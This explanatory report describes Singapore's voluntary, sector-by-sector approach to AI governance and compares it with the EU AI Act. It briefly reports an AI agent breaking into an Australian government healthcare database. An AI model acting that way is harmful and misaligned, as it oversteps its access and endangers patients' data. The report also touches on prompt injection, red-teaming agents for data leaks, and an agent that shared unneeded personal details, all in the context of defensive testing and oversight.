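# Singapore's light-touch approach: governing AI without a horizontal AI act

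## What is Singapore's approach, and how does it differ from the EU AI Act?

Singapore has no general AI law. Its government publishes voluntary guidance, lets each sector's regulator set expectations for AI in that sector, relies on existing law for most harms, and legislates on AI only when a particular harm seems to need it. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets rules for AI systems across all sectors and member states.

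### Four kinds of instrument

The EU AI Act is a horizontal law, a single statute that sets rules for AI across all sectors. Singapore has no such law, as the law firm Drew & Napier confirms in the Singapore chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Singapore's legislation also has no clear definition of AI, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, which finds one only in a voluntary framework from 2020. Singapore has less need for a definition without a horizontal law, because nobody can apply a statute about AI as such without first settling what counts as AI, whereas a rule about hiring can mostly do without a definition.

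Singapore's approach instead starts with a set of voluntary frameworks, published government guidance that organisations can ignore without breaking a rule or facing a penalty. The newest is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers AI agents, systems that carry out actions such as payments or database changes with limited human supervision.

Sectoral guidance, in which a regulator sets out what it expects of AI used in its field, is narrower and carries more weight. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risk, and institutions to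 answer for risks from third-party AI as well as their own. Such guidelines are not law. MAS's general position is that breaching a guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but that an institution's record of following guidelines can affect how risky MAS judges it to be, and for that reason few banks would treat them as optional.

A targeted law is a statute that addresses one harm rather than AI in general. The usual example is the 2024 elections amendment, which bans realistic fake depictions of candidates in online election advertising. Drew & Napier note that the words "artificial intelligence" had never appeared in Singapore's legislation before this amendment.

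How the government chooses among these instruments is only partly clear. In July 2026 Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked what thresholds would make a high-risk AI deployment warrant regulation, and whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) gave no threshold but listed three considerations: how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It did not commit to requiring human oversight. "High-risk" has no legal definition in Singapore, though ministers often use the term. The ministry explained that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for later policy. Guidance is therefore partly a way for the government to see how a rule works before deciding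 whether to make it compulsory. When another member asked about mandatory disclosures for AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare and services for children, MDDI described the existing guidelines on chatbot transparency as a voluntary baseline and referred to its answer to Yeo.

### Who does what

MDDI leads AI policy. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which sits under MDDI, issues the Model Frameworks and developed AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit for checking AI systems against governance principles. The Personal Data Protection Commission, which oversees the privacy statute, is part of IMDA and co-issued the early frameworks. In June 2023 the government launched the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit wholly owned by IMDA, to involve outside companies in building the testing tools. The foundation had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026,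 according to the government's *NAIS update*, the latest revision of the National AI Strategy.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute researches how to test and evaluate AI models. In 2024, the government gave that role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The institute has no power to license or block a model.

MAS and the Ministry of Health differ from the other bodies because they and their agencies already regulate the firms they advise. The health ministry and the Health Sciences Authority updated their AI in Healthcare Guidelines in 2026. The guidelines set out good practice, but the authority also registers medical devices that use machine learning, and nobody may use such a device until it is registered. Since February 2026, a National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has coordinated the whole effort, including regulation, research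 and investment promotion. None of these bodies is responsible for enforcing AI rules across the economy, because Singapore has no such rules.

### From 2019 to the end of 2026

IMDA and the data protection commission published the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. Both editions covered what officials now call traditional AI, meaning systems that make predictions from historical data. AI Verify followed in May 2022. IMDA put a framework for generative AI out for consultation in January 2024 and finalised it that May. In January 2026 it issued the framework for agents, which the government describes as the first such guidelines from any government.

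Since 2024, Singapore's government has changed what it says about AI legislation more than it has changed its instruments, and the need for a horizontal AI law is now officially an open question. In 2024 Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, said that there were no immediate plans for overarching AI laws. Magzter's *Singapore's Twin Engine Approach to AI Regulation* reports the remark alongside a preference for using existing laws and updating them where they fall short. On 20 May 2026 Teo announced a strategy update, recorded in MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), in which the government promised to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" while keeping its approach "practical and calibrated". Its next steps include assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation. Drew & Napier's chapter, dated one day later, still reported no immediate plans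 for an omnibus law. The two statements can both be true, since a government may assess a law that it does not expect to pass soon.

More such signals followed in the autumn. On 17 September Teo suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Ten days later CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had called for common international rules and testing standards, and potentially a new institution to manage AI risks.

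Then, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database, members of parliament asked how well Singapore's own systems would withstand AI agents. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Elysia Tan, 2026) describes the breach as the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Teo replied on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that evening that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. On 4 November another senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, spoke of working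 with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Like the October statements, hers did not promise a bill.

### How the EU AI Act works

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, described in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, face no specific requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, companies must tell people that they are dealing with a machine and must label AI-generated content. High-risk systems pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Unacceptable-risk systems, including those that manipulate and deceive people, are illegal. Article 5 of the Act also bans, among other things, some forms of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition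 databases.

Most of the Act's detail concerns the high-risk tier. A system falls into this tier if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside check, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's third annex, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and parts of education and policing. The provider must manage risks across the system's life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in activity logs and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for most of the listed uses. Like Singapore, the EU therefore relies heavily on companies checking their own work, but in the EU a company that skips the check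 breaks the law.

Since August 2025, a separate chapter of the EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Providers must document their models, give information about them to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Singapore imposes no comparable duties on model developers.

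The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, authorities in each member state handle most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Article 99 caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It caps fines for breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, at €15 million or 3%. Article 101 applies the second cap to providers of general-purpose models.

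Much of this is not yet in operation. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses on the list and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as *The National Law Review* (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. That ban started on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

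### The two systems side by side

| | Singapore's AI-specific instruments | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Frameworks are voluntary; sectoral guidelines set expectations; targeted laws bind | Binding throughout the EU |
| Scope | One type of AI, one sector or one harm at a time | All sectors, with duties that rise with risk |
| Who checks | The organisation itself, or a tester it chooses; sector regulators in their own fields | The provider or an outside assessor before sale; the AI Office and national authorities afterwards |
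| Penalties | None for ignoring a framework; supervisory consequences in finance; penalties under targeted laws | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Speed of revision | Months for a framework; longer for the financial guidelines | Years for the original Act; about eight months for the 2026 amendment |

Singapore's advantage in the last row is a little smaller than one might expect. Drew & Napier make the usual argument for guidelines, that regulators can issue and amend them quickly, and the generative AI framework did go from draft to final text in about four months. But MAS consulted on its guidelines in 2025, issued them in October 2026 and has given institutions until 7 October 2028 to meet the last sections, two months after the later of the EU's postponed dates.

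The EU AI Act classes a tool that sorts job applications as high-risk, so from December 2027 its maker will have to meet the Act's requirements before selling it, even if the tool has never treated an applicant unfairly. In Singapore, the maker has no AI-specific duty to meet before sale. The law instead applies to the employer, who must hire fairly whatever software it uses and is responsible if the software discriminates. An EU authority can act on missing logs or poor documentation, whereas Singapore's rules are used mainly when someone complains about the outcome.

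"Light-touch" therefore describes most of the instruments that Singapore has written for AI, but it is misleading as a description of Singapore's law as a whole. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that broad legislation, such as the Personal Data Protection Act and the Broadcasting Act, already covers many AI risks. In another reply, MDDI added the Online Criminal Harms Act, the misinformation laws, and ordinary tort and contract principles, which the courts can apply to harm from a language model's output. Several of these are strict. On fake sexual images, for example, the EU has now banned the apps that make them, while Singapore amended its Penal Code in 2025 to make it easier to prosecute people who generate them, and created a right for victims to sue.

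## How do the voluntary frameworks and AI Verify work?

An organisation can follow the Model Frameworks' advice, test its systems with AI Verify, or do both, but neither leads to a licence or an official approval.

### The frameworks for traditional and generative AI

The 2020 framework is for organisations that use traditional AI to make or support decisions. It advises them to assign internal responsibility for AI, manage their data and models, and tell the people affected what the system does. It also advises them to decide how much human involvement each kind of decision needs, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. For example, a shop can reasonably let software recommend products without supervision, but a hospital would want a doctor to make the final diagnosis.

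The 2024 generative AI framework has nine dimensions, according to the AI Verify Foundation. They cover who is accountable for a system, the data behind it, how developers build and deploy it, how they test it and keep it secure, how they report incidents, how people can tell where content came from, research on safety, and the use of AI for the public good. Some of its advice is for model developers, because a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model cannot document the training data or repair the model's faults. Other advice, such as that on research, is partly for governments. This wider audience makes the framework less useful as a to-do list for any one company.

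### The agentic framework, applied to a refund agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives practical advice to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The current version (1.5) draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Its advice has four dimensions: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility.

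Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to read customers' complaints, look up their orders and pay refunds. To assess the risks, the retailer would consider what could make a failure serious and what could make one likely. A failure could be serious because the agent moves money, sees personal data and takes actions that are hard to reverse. The agent also reads text from strangers, which makes failure more likely because some of them may try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to make the agent misbehave.

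The retailer would then limit those risks by giving the agent only the access it needs. The agent could look up the order and refund the original card, but it could not search the web or edit customer accounts. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to limits written in a prompt. For example, a payment system that rejects any refund above S$200 is more dependable than an instruction to stay below S$200, which the model may misread or an attacker may override. The agent should also have its own identity in the company's systems, a named person or department responsible for it, and no wider permissions than the person who authorises it. Some risk will remain, and IMDA leaves the retailer to decide whether it is acceptable.

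One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn this into a rule. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The retailer could sort refunds similarly.

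To make humans accountable, the retailer first divides up the work. Managers decide what the agent may do, the product team builds and tests it, the security team tries to break it, and the contract with any outside supplier states who is responsible for what. The retailer must also decide when a human has to approve a refund. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes systems in which a human approves only payments above a preset amount. Under the framework, the retailer could require approval for every refund or only for those above an amount it chooses.

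Human approval catches few errors if staff click "yes" without checking what they are approving. People tend to over-trust a system that has usually been right, which is known as automation bias. IMDA therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take. If staff approve 500 refunds in a row at two seconds each, they are probably not reading them. A low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, so the retailer would need to check a sample of approved refunds to find out.

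The technical controls apply throughout the agent's life cycle. Before launch, the retailer would test whether the agent calls the right tools with the right inputs and in the right order, follows the refund policy, and asks for approval when it should. It would run the same cases several times, because an agent can handle identical complaints differently. The retailer would also test the agent alongside any other agents it uses. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Even if each agent passed its own tests, the first could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks.

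Testers who check only an agent's final result can miss why it failed. Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. From the logs of its reasoning, the testers learned that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had. They could then write more specific instructions.

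After launch, the retailer would start small, log every action, set alerts for odd patterns and be ready to switch the agent off. GovTech, the government's technology agency, also started small when it introduced coding agents. At first, only its own staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The retailer should review the agent again if the model or refund policy changes.

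The retailer again does most of the work under "end-user responsibility", so the name is slightly misleading. The retailer should tell customers at the start of the chat that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent can decide, how it uses their data, and which human to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with the agent need training in its common failures and enough practice to process refunds by hand when it is unavailable.

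The framework does not settle how careful the law requires a company to be. Cai Yinzhou, a member of parliament, asked in August 2026 what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy agents. MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework and said that controls should be proportionate to an agent's risks and autonomy, but did not give a more exact standard.

### AI Verify step by step

AI Verify is based on 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. For each principle, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework for Traditional and Generative AI* sets out desired outcomes, processes for reaching them, and the evidence that would show a company has followed each process. Under transparency, for example,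 one process is to tell the relevant people that a product uses AI, and the evidence is a record of having told them.

The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each of these items, called process checks, and can add an explanation. A "yes" means that the company has documents showing that it did something, not necessarily that it did it well. The 2023 version had 85 checks, while the checklist now on the foundation's website, apparently the one for generative AI, has 106.

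The technical tests cover only three of the principles. The company loads its model and a test dataset into the toolkit, which feeds the data to the model and examines only the outputs. The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to the model's predictions. The robustness test alters the data slightly and measures how far accuracy falls. The fairness test compares the model's results for different groups. All three tests are for traditional models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers.

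The toolkit then combines the answers and test results in a report. A sample, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), covers an invented company's credit-risk model. The company answered "yes" to 32 process checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% on altered data, and the report warns that it may not be robust. The summary page still lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run" because it counts every test that finished, whatever the result, which could easily mislead someone who read only that page. A chart shows gender and race among the eight inputs that drive the model's predictions, but the advice beside it is only that the company consider telling stakeholders which factors matter.

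AI Verify testing produces a report rather than a certificate. AI Verify Foundation (2023) describes AI Verify as having no pass or fail because it does not define ethical standards. At the launch, the government also cautioned that testing does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias (MDDI, *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*).

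Developers and owners can run the tests themselves, keeping the model and data on their own systems, or hire an outside tester. They also decide who sees the report. One process check encourages sharing it with interested parties, but a company can answer "no" to that check too.

### A hypothetical loan model

In a hypothetical example, a bank tests a loan model on past applicants whose repayment records it knows. The model approves 60 of 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B.

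The bank first has to choose what "fair" means. According to the AI Verify Foundation's user guide, there are more than 20 fairness metrics, and no model can satisfy all of them at once. AI Verify offers some common ones and a short series of questions to help users choose. A bank that cares most about creditworthy people getting loans, and whose staff make the final decision, would arrive at "true positive rate parity". This metric compares the share of creditworthy applicants the model approves in each group. Here the shares are 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean equal treatment on this measure.

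The same model could look perfectly fair under a different metric. Suppose it also approves 20 people in group A and 15 in group B who later default. "Positive predictive value parity" compares the share of approved applicants in each group who are creditworthy, and that share is the same for both groups.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of creditworthy applicants approved | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 points |
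| Share of approved applicants who are creditworthy | 60 of 80 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 0 points |

Both rows are correct, and the framework lets the system's owner pick the metric. The bank also decides whether a 15-point gap is too large. According to the sample report, a company need do nothing further if it considers a gap negligible and acceptable. Otherwise it can look for bias in its data, change the model or correct the model's outputs.

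A bank should also check the definitions, because the user guide appears to have swapped two of them. It describes false negative rate parity in terms of errors among actual negatives, but a false negative is an actual positive that the model classified as negative.

### Testing generative AI and agents

These tests do not suit a chatbot, because its answers are free text and often have no single correct version. In May 2025 IMDA extended the process checks to generative AI, adding items such as labelling AI-generated content. For technical testing, the foundation had already released Project Moonshot, a free open-source toolkit. It scores a language model application on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), attacks it with automated red teaming (prompts designed to provoke bad output), and produces a standard report (AI Verify Foundation, 2024). The company's own staff decide whether the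 scores are good enough for the intended use.

Benchmarks are of fairly little use for predicting how a model will behave once a company has connected it to its own databases and software. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA set up the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to study that problem. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The testers examined whole applications because the tolerable error rate depends on the use (lower in a clinic than in customer service) and every added connection can fail.

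The pilot's main finding, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This affects the cost of testing, because a company cannot rely on a toolkit alone. The pilot was designed to learn how to test generative AI applications, and the organisations in it had volunteered, so it cannot show how safe such applications are in general.

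The pilot led to voluntary testing guidelines, the Starter Kit, which according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* initially covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. It also led to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme that continues to pair companies with testers. In one sandbox project, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company, for data leaks. The testers logged in as users with limited access and asked increasingly indirect questions about information they were not authorised to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those authorised users received.

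On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a second starter kit, for AI agents. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step method that begins with identifying risks and designing tests.

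IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms that day, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), and the AI Verify Foundation has since named a first batch of accredited firms. Under the terms in the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's technical competence, finances, capacity and track record, and the firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and does not certify the AI systems that the firm tests. A test covers only the agreed risks at the time of testing, so a company that later changes its model cannot rely on the old result.

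### Mappings to American and international standards

IMDA has published "crosswalks" that match items in AI Verify with those in other frameworks. Two are with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one from 2023 for its AI Risk Management Framework and one from 2025 for that framework's generative AI profile. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* describes another mapping, to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

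The mapping can reduce duplicated paperwork by showing a company where evidence gathered for an AI Verify check might also be useful under the other framework. But it only compares documents, so it cannot show that a company has followed either one or that its AI is safe. It also does not transfer legal or official status. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still needs an audit against that standard, and NIST's framework is voluntary, so matching it does not amount to approval by an American regulator.

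Singapore has also proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore, the agency that oversees national standards, expects it to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. That would fix a more basic weakness than the mappings can, because two companies can currently both report red-teaming a chatbot after doing very different amounts of work.

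### Adoption and effect

The available numbers mostly measure participation. The foundation has 250 or more corporate members, but they have not necessarily tested anything with AI Verify. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that more than 100 people from at least 33 companies took part in the 2025 pilot as volunteers. Neither number shows how many companies use the tools regularly, or what share of AI systems in Singapore has been tested with them.

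There is even less evidence on harm. The case studies in the agentic framework usefully describe practice, but the results they quantify are mainly savings of money and time. Dayos cut its annual licensing costs by $121,000, and a tool from Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, reduced a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither case study compares errors or harm before and after the company adopted its safeguards, so they cannot show whether following the framework made the agents safer.

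## When does Singapore make rules binding?

Members of parliament asked the government several times in 2026 when it would turn AI guidance into law, but none of them got a test they could apply. MDDI came closest in its July reply to Alex Yeo, which listed deployment, harm and existing measures as three considerations. MDDI also said that where existing measures fall short, the government will act if "a suitable response can be designed". A serious harm that no law covers might therefore still not lead to a rule if officials don't yet know what a workable rule would look like.

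That condition probably matters most for AI agents. In May, Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary agentic framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger. It restated the framework's advice on human review and said it would keep monitoring each sector's use of agents and adjust the framework as necessary, though an adjusted framework would still be voluntary.

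A day later Cai Yinzhou asked about strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. MDDI said it shared the concern and would study whether there were gaps in accountability. When Cai asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI referred him to the July reply.

Singapore's ministers weigh considerations case by case when deciding which rules to make binding. Companies therefore have no threshold to check in advance, unlike model developers under the EU's computing limit. The laws Singapore has passed are a better guide to what it will make binding than the considerations are.

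### General laws

The Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) binds most private organisations whether or not they use AI. An organisation normally needs consent, or a legal exception, to use personal data. It must also protect the data, make a reasonable effort to ensure it is accurate before using it to make a decision about someone, and report serious breaches. The Personal Data Protection Commission can fine an organisation up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. In 2024 the commission published non-binding guidelines on how the Act applies to AI systems that make recommendations and decisions.

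The Workplace Fairness Act currently gives less protection than ministers' answers might suggest. MDDI listed it in October 2025 among the broad laws that cover many AI risks, but still called it "upcoming" in July 2026. Parliament passed the Act in January 2025 and a companion law on disputes that November, and the government planned to bring both into force by the end of 2027. Until then, the main protection against unfair hiring is the tripartite guidelines agreed between the government, employers and unions. The Ministry of Manpower can enforce them by restricting an employer's ability to hire foreign workers.

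### Targeted laws

The election law of October 2024 is the clearest case of Singapore deciding that guidance was not enough. It bans online election advertising that contains digitally generated or manipulated content showing a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban applies only if the content is realistic enough for some members of the public to reasonably believe it. The law therefore does not ban obvious cartoons or genuine but unflattering videos. It covers fakes made by splicing real recordings by hand as well as those made with a generative model.

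The ban applies from the day the President issues the writ of election until polling closes. The Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, can order whoever posted the content, a social media company or an internet provider to remove it or block access to it in Singapore. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else who disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. The ban first applied in the May 2025 general election.

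This law fits the July considerations well. The harm is specific, a correction that arrives after polling day is of little use, and the drafters could describe the forbidden content in a sentence or two. The short period also limits the effect on free speech. But the ban does not cover a fake video posted a month before the writ, so the government would have to rely on its general misinformation law for that video.

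The Online Criminal Harms Act, passed in 2023, uses similar orders but covers crime in general. Police can have scam content or accounts blocked, whether a person or a model wrote the messages. In September 2025 they used the Act to order Meta to do more against scammers impersonating government office holders on Facebook, with a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply.

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, passed in November 2025, lets victims of online abuse sue. It also provides for an Online Safety Commission that can order platforms to take down harmful material or restrict the accounts behind it. The Act covers 13 kinds of harm, including the abuse of realistic fake material, but the government planned to phase them in, starting with harms such as harassment, stalking and intimate image abuse.

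All three laws deal with harmful content or conduct, mostly after it appears, and orders under them apply to the people who post it and the companies that carry it. None of the laws requires developers to test a model before release, and more laws of this type would not add that requirement.

### Guidelines with a regulator behind them

A guideline from a regulator that licenses its readers is somewhere between advice and law. A bank that neglects MAS's guidelines commits no offence, but it can expect closer supervision if MAS comes to see it as risky, and MAS can follow up with directions that do bind. Breaching a direction is a criminal offence, according to Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?*

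MAS can also turn a guideline into law. In 2019, it put key parts of its technology risk guidelines, such as those on security patches and administrator accounts, into a binding notice on cyber hygiene. Financial institutions had a year to comply. This is probably the best precedent for how AI rules in finance could become binding, because MAS would not need a new statute.

The AI risk management guidelines are final but not yet in effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls across an AI system's life cycle and on the institution's own capabilities start a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that MAS wants institutions to apply all of them in proportion to risk.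 A small insurer with one chatbot therefore need not do as much as a large bank.

The guidelines cover agents, but MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, Benicia Tan reports. It has also worked with financial and technology firms on a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. The paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's intended actions before it takes them, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). If a bank authorised an agent to move up to S$10,000 between a client's accounts, a checkpoint could stop a transfer of S$50,000 or one to someone else's account. Firms have tested the idea in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, but it is still an industry proposal.

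In healthcare, whether AI software is subject to binding rules of its own depends on what it does. A model used to detect tumours in scans is a medical device and must be registered, but one used to predict missed appointments normally is not, so only the AI in Healthcare Guidelines (AIHGle 2.0) and general law apply to it. Hospitals and clinics need a licence from the health ministry, and doctors answer to their professional council, whatever software they use. The guidelines do not create liability themselves, but a court hearing a negligence claim might well consider them when deciding what a careful hospital would have done.

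### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a Singapore company with 40 employees buys a tool to rank 300 job applicants, and the tool marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. Of the 50 applicants it marks down, 40 are mothers who left work to look after children. The tool receives no data on applicants' sex or family status.

The PDPA applies in full to the company, even if the vendor processes the CVs, but it gives applicants fairly little protection. An employer can use personal data without consent where this is necessary to judge whether someone is suitable for a job. A rejected applicant can ask for her personal data, but the employer can withhold opinions it keeps only for such evaluations, which may well include the tool's score. She could therefore find it hard to learn why the tool gave her a low score.

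The Workplace Fairness Act, once in force, will cover this company, since the initial exemption is for employers with fewer than 25 staff. It will forbid the company to reject applicants because of characteristics such as sex, pregnancy or caregiving responsibilities. But the Act covers only direct discrimination, so it leaves out a rule about career gaps that applies to everyone but hurts mothers more, which is indirect discrimination. This is a serious limit for AI, because a screening model with no access to a protected characteristic can still use data correlated with it.

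| Duty | In Singapore | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Handle applicants' data lawfully | Binding (PDPA) | Binding (data protection law) |
| Do not reject people for a protected characteristic | Guidelines backed by limits on hiring foreigners; binding once the Workplace Fairness Act starts | Binding (equality law) |
| Avoid neutral criteria that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group | Not in the Workplace Fairness Act | Binding (equality law) |
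| Check the tool's training data for bias | Voluntary | Binding on the maker from December 2027 |
| Assign a trained person to oversee the tool, and keep its logs | Voluntary | Binding on the employer from December 2027 |
| Tell applicants that the employer is using the tool | Voluntary | Binding on the employer from December 2027 |
| Explain the tool's role in a rejection on request | Voluntary | Binding on the employer under the AI Act |

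Only the last four rows are due to the AI Act. The mothers' best argument in the EU would come from equality law decades older than the AI Act, and Singapore could close that gap by amending the Workplace Fairness Act, without an AI law. The AI Act would make the problem easier to discover, because the maker would have to check for bias and applicants would know that a machine had ranked them.

### What moved in 2026

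Ministers spoke about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and agents far more in the second half of 2026 than in the first, but they did not announce a law on either subject. The firmest step was the MAS guidelines, and the rest was voluntary guidance, studies and proposals to other countries.

In March, *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), in the ruling party's Petir, quoted Josephine Teo presenting the agentic framework as a way to keep humans in charge. In social media posts on 2 October, she talked about clear limits on AI as well as guidance, as part of a "multi-layered" defence that also included stronger cybersecurity and human oversight, according to Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*.

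CNA reported on 6 October that Singapore is studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. This is the most direct sign that some guidance could become binding, although the safeguards could equally be stricter guidelines or technical standards.

Tan Kiat How described a review of existing frameworks the next day, but MDDI had already announced it in the same words in a written reply in October 2025. The government published the agentic framework between the two statements, so the review has produced something, but the framework is voluntary. Tan Kiat How also said, as reported by Elysia Tan, that sector regulators already work with operators of critical infrastructure on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not". Binding rules for agents may well appear first in critical infrastructure, in sectors such as energy or banking where a regulator already has the powers.

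The government is also studying whether AI agents need official identities. On 4 November Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a registry where anyone could verify who an agent acts for and what it may do. Jasmin Lau supported the aim but said only that the government would assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed, according to AsiaOne. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could be used to identify agents. GovTech is building an internal registry of the government's AI agents and the officers responsible for them. A registry would help investigators find the person behind an agent, but would not by itself make that person liable.

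The other moves are proposals. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that Teo made her comparison with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post on 17 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Taken literally, the comparison would imply major new powers, though Teo's own wording was looser. Aviation authorities certify aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground them afterwards, and no body in Singapore has such powers over AI models.

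At the United Nations on 26 September, Vivian Balakrishnan proposed a framework convention on AI safety. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, creates institutions and usually leaves detailed duties to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. The proposed convention would bind only the countries that joined. Treaties do not automatically become domestic law in Singapore, so Parliament would probably have to legislate before any new duties applied to companies.

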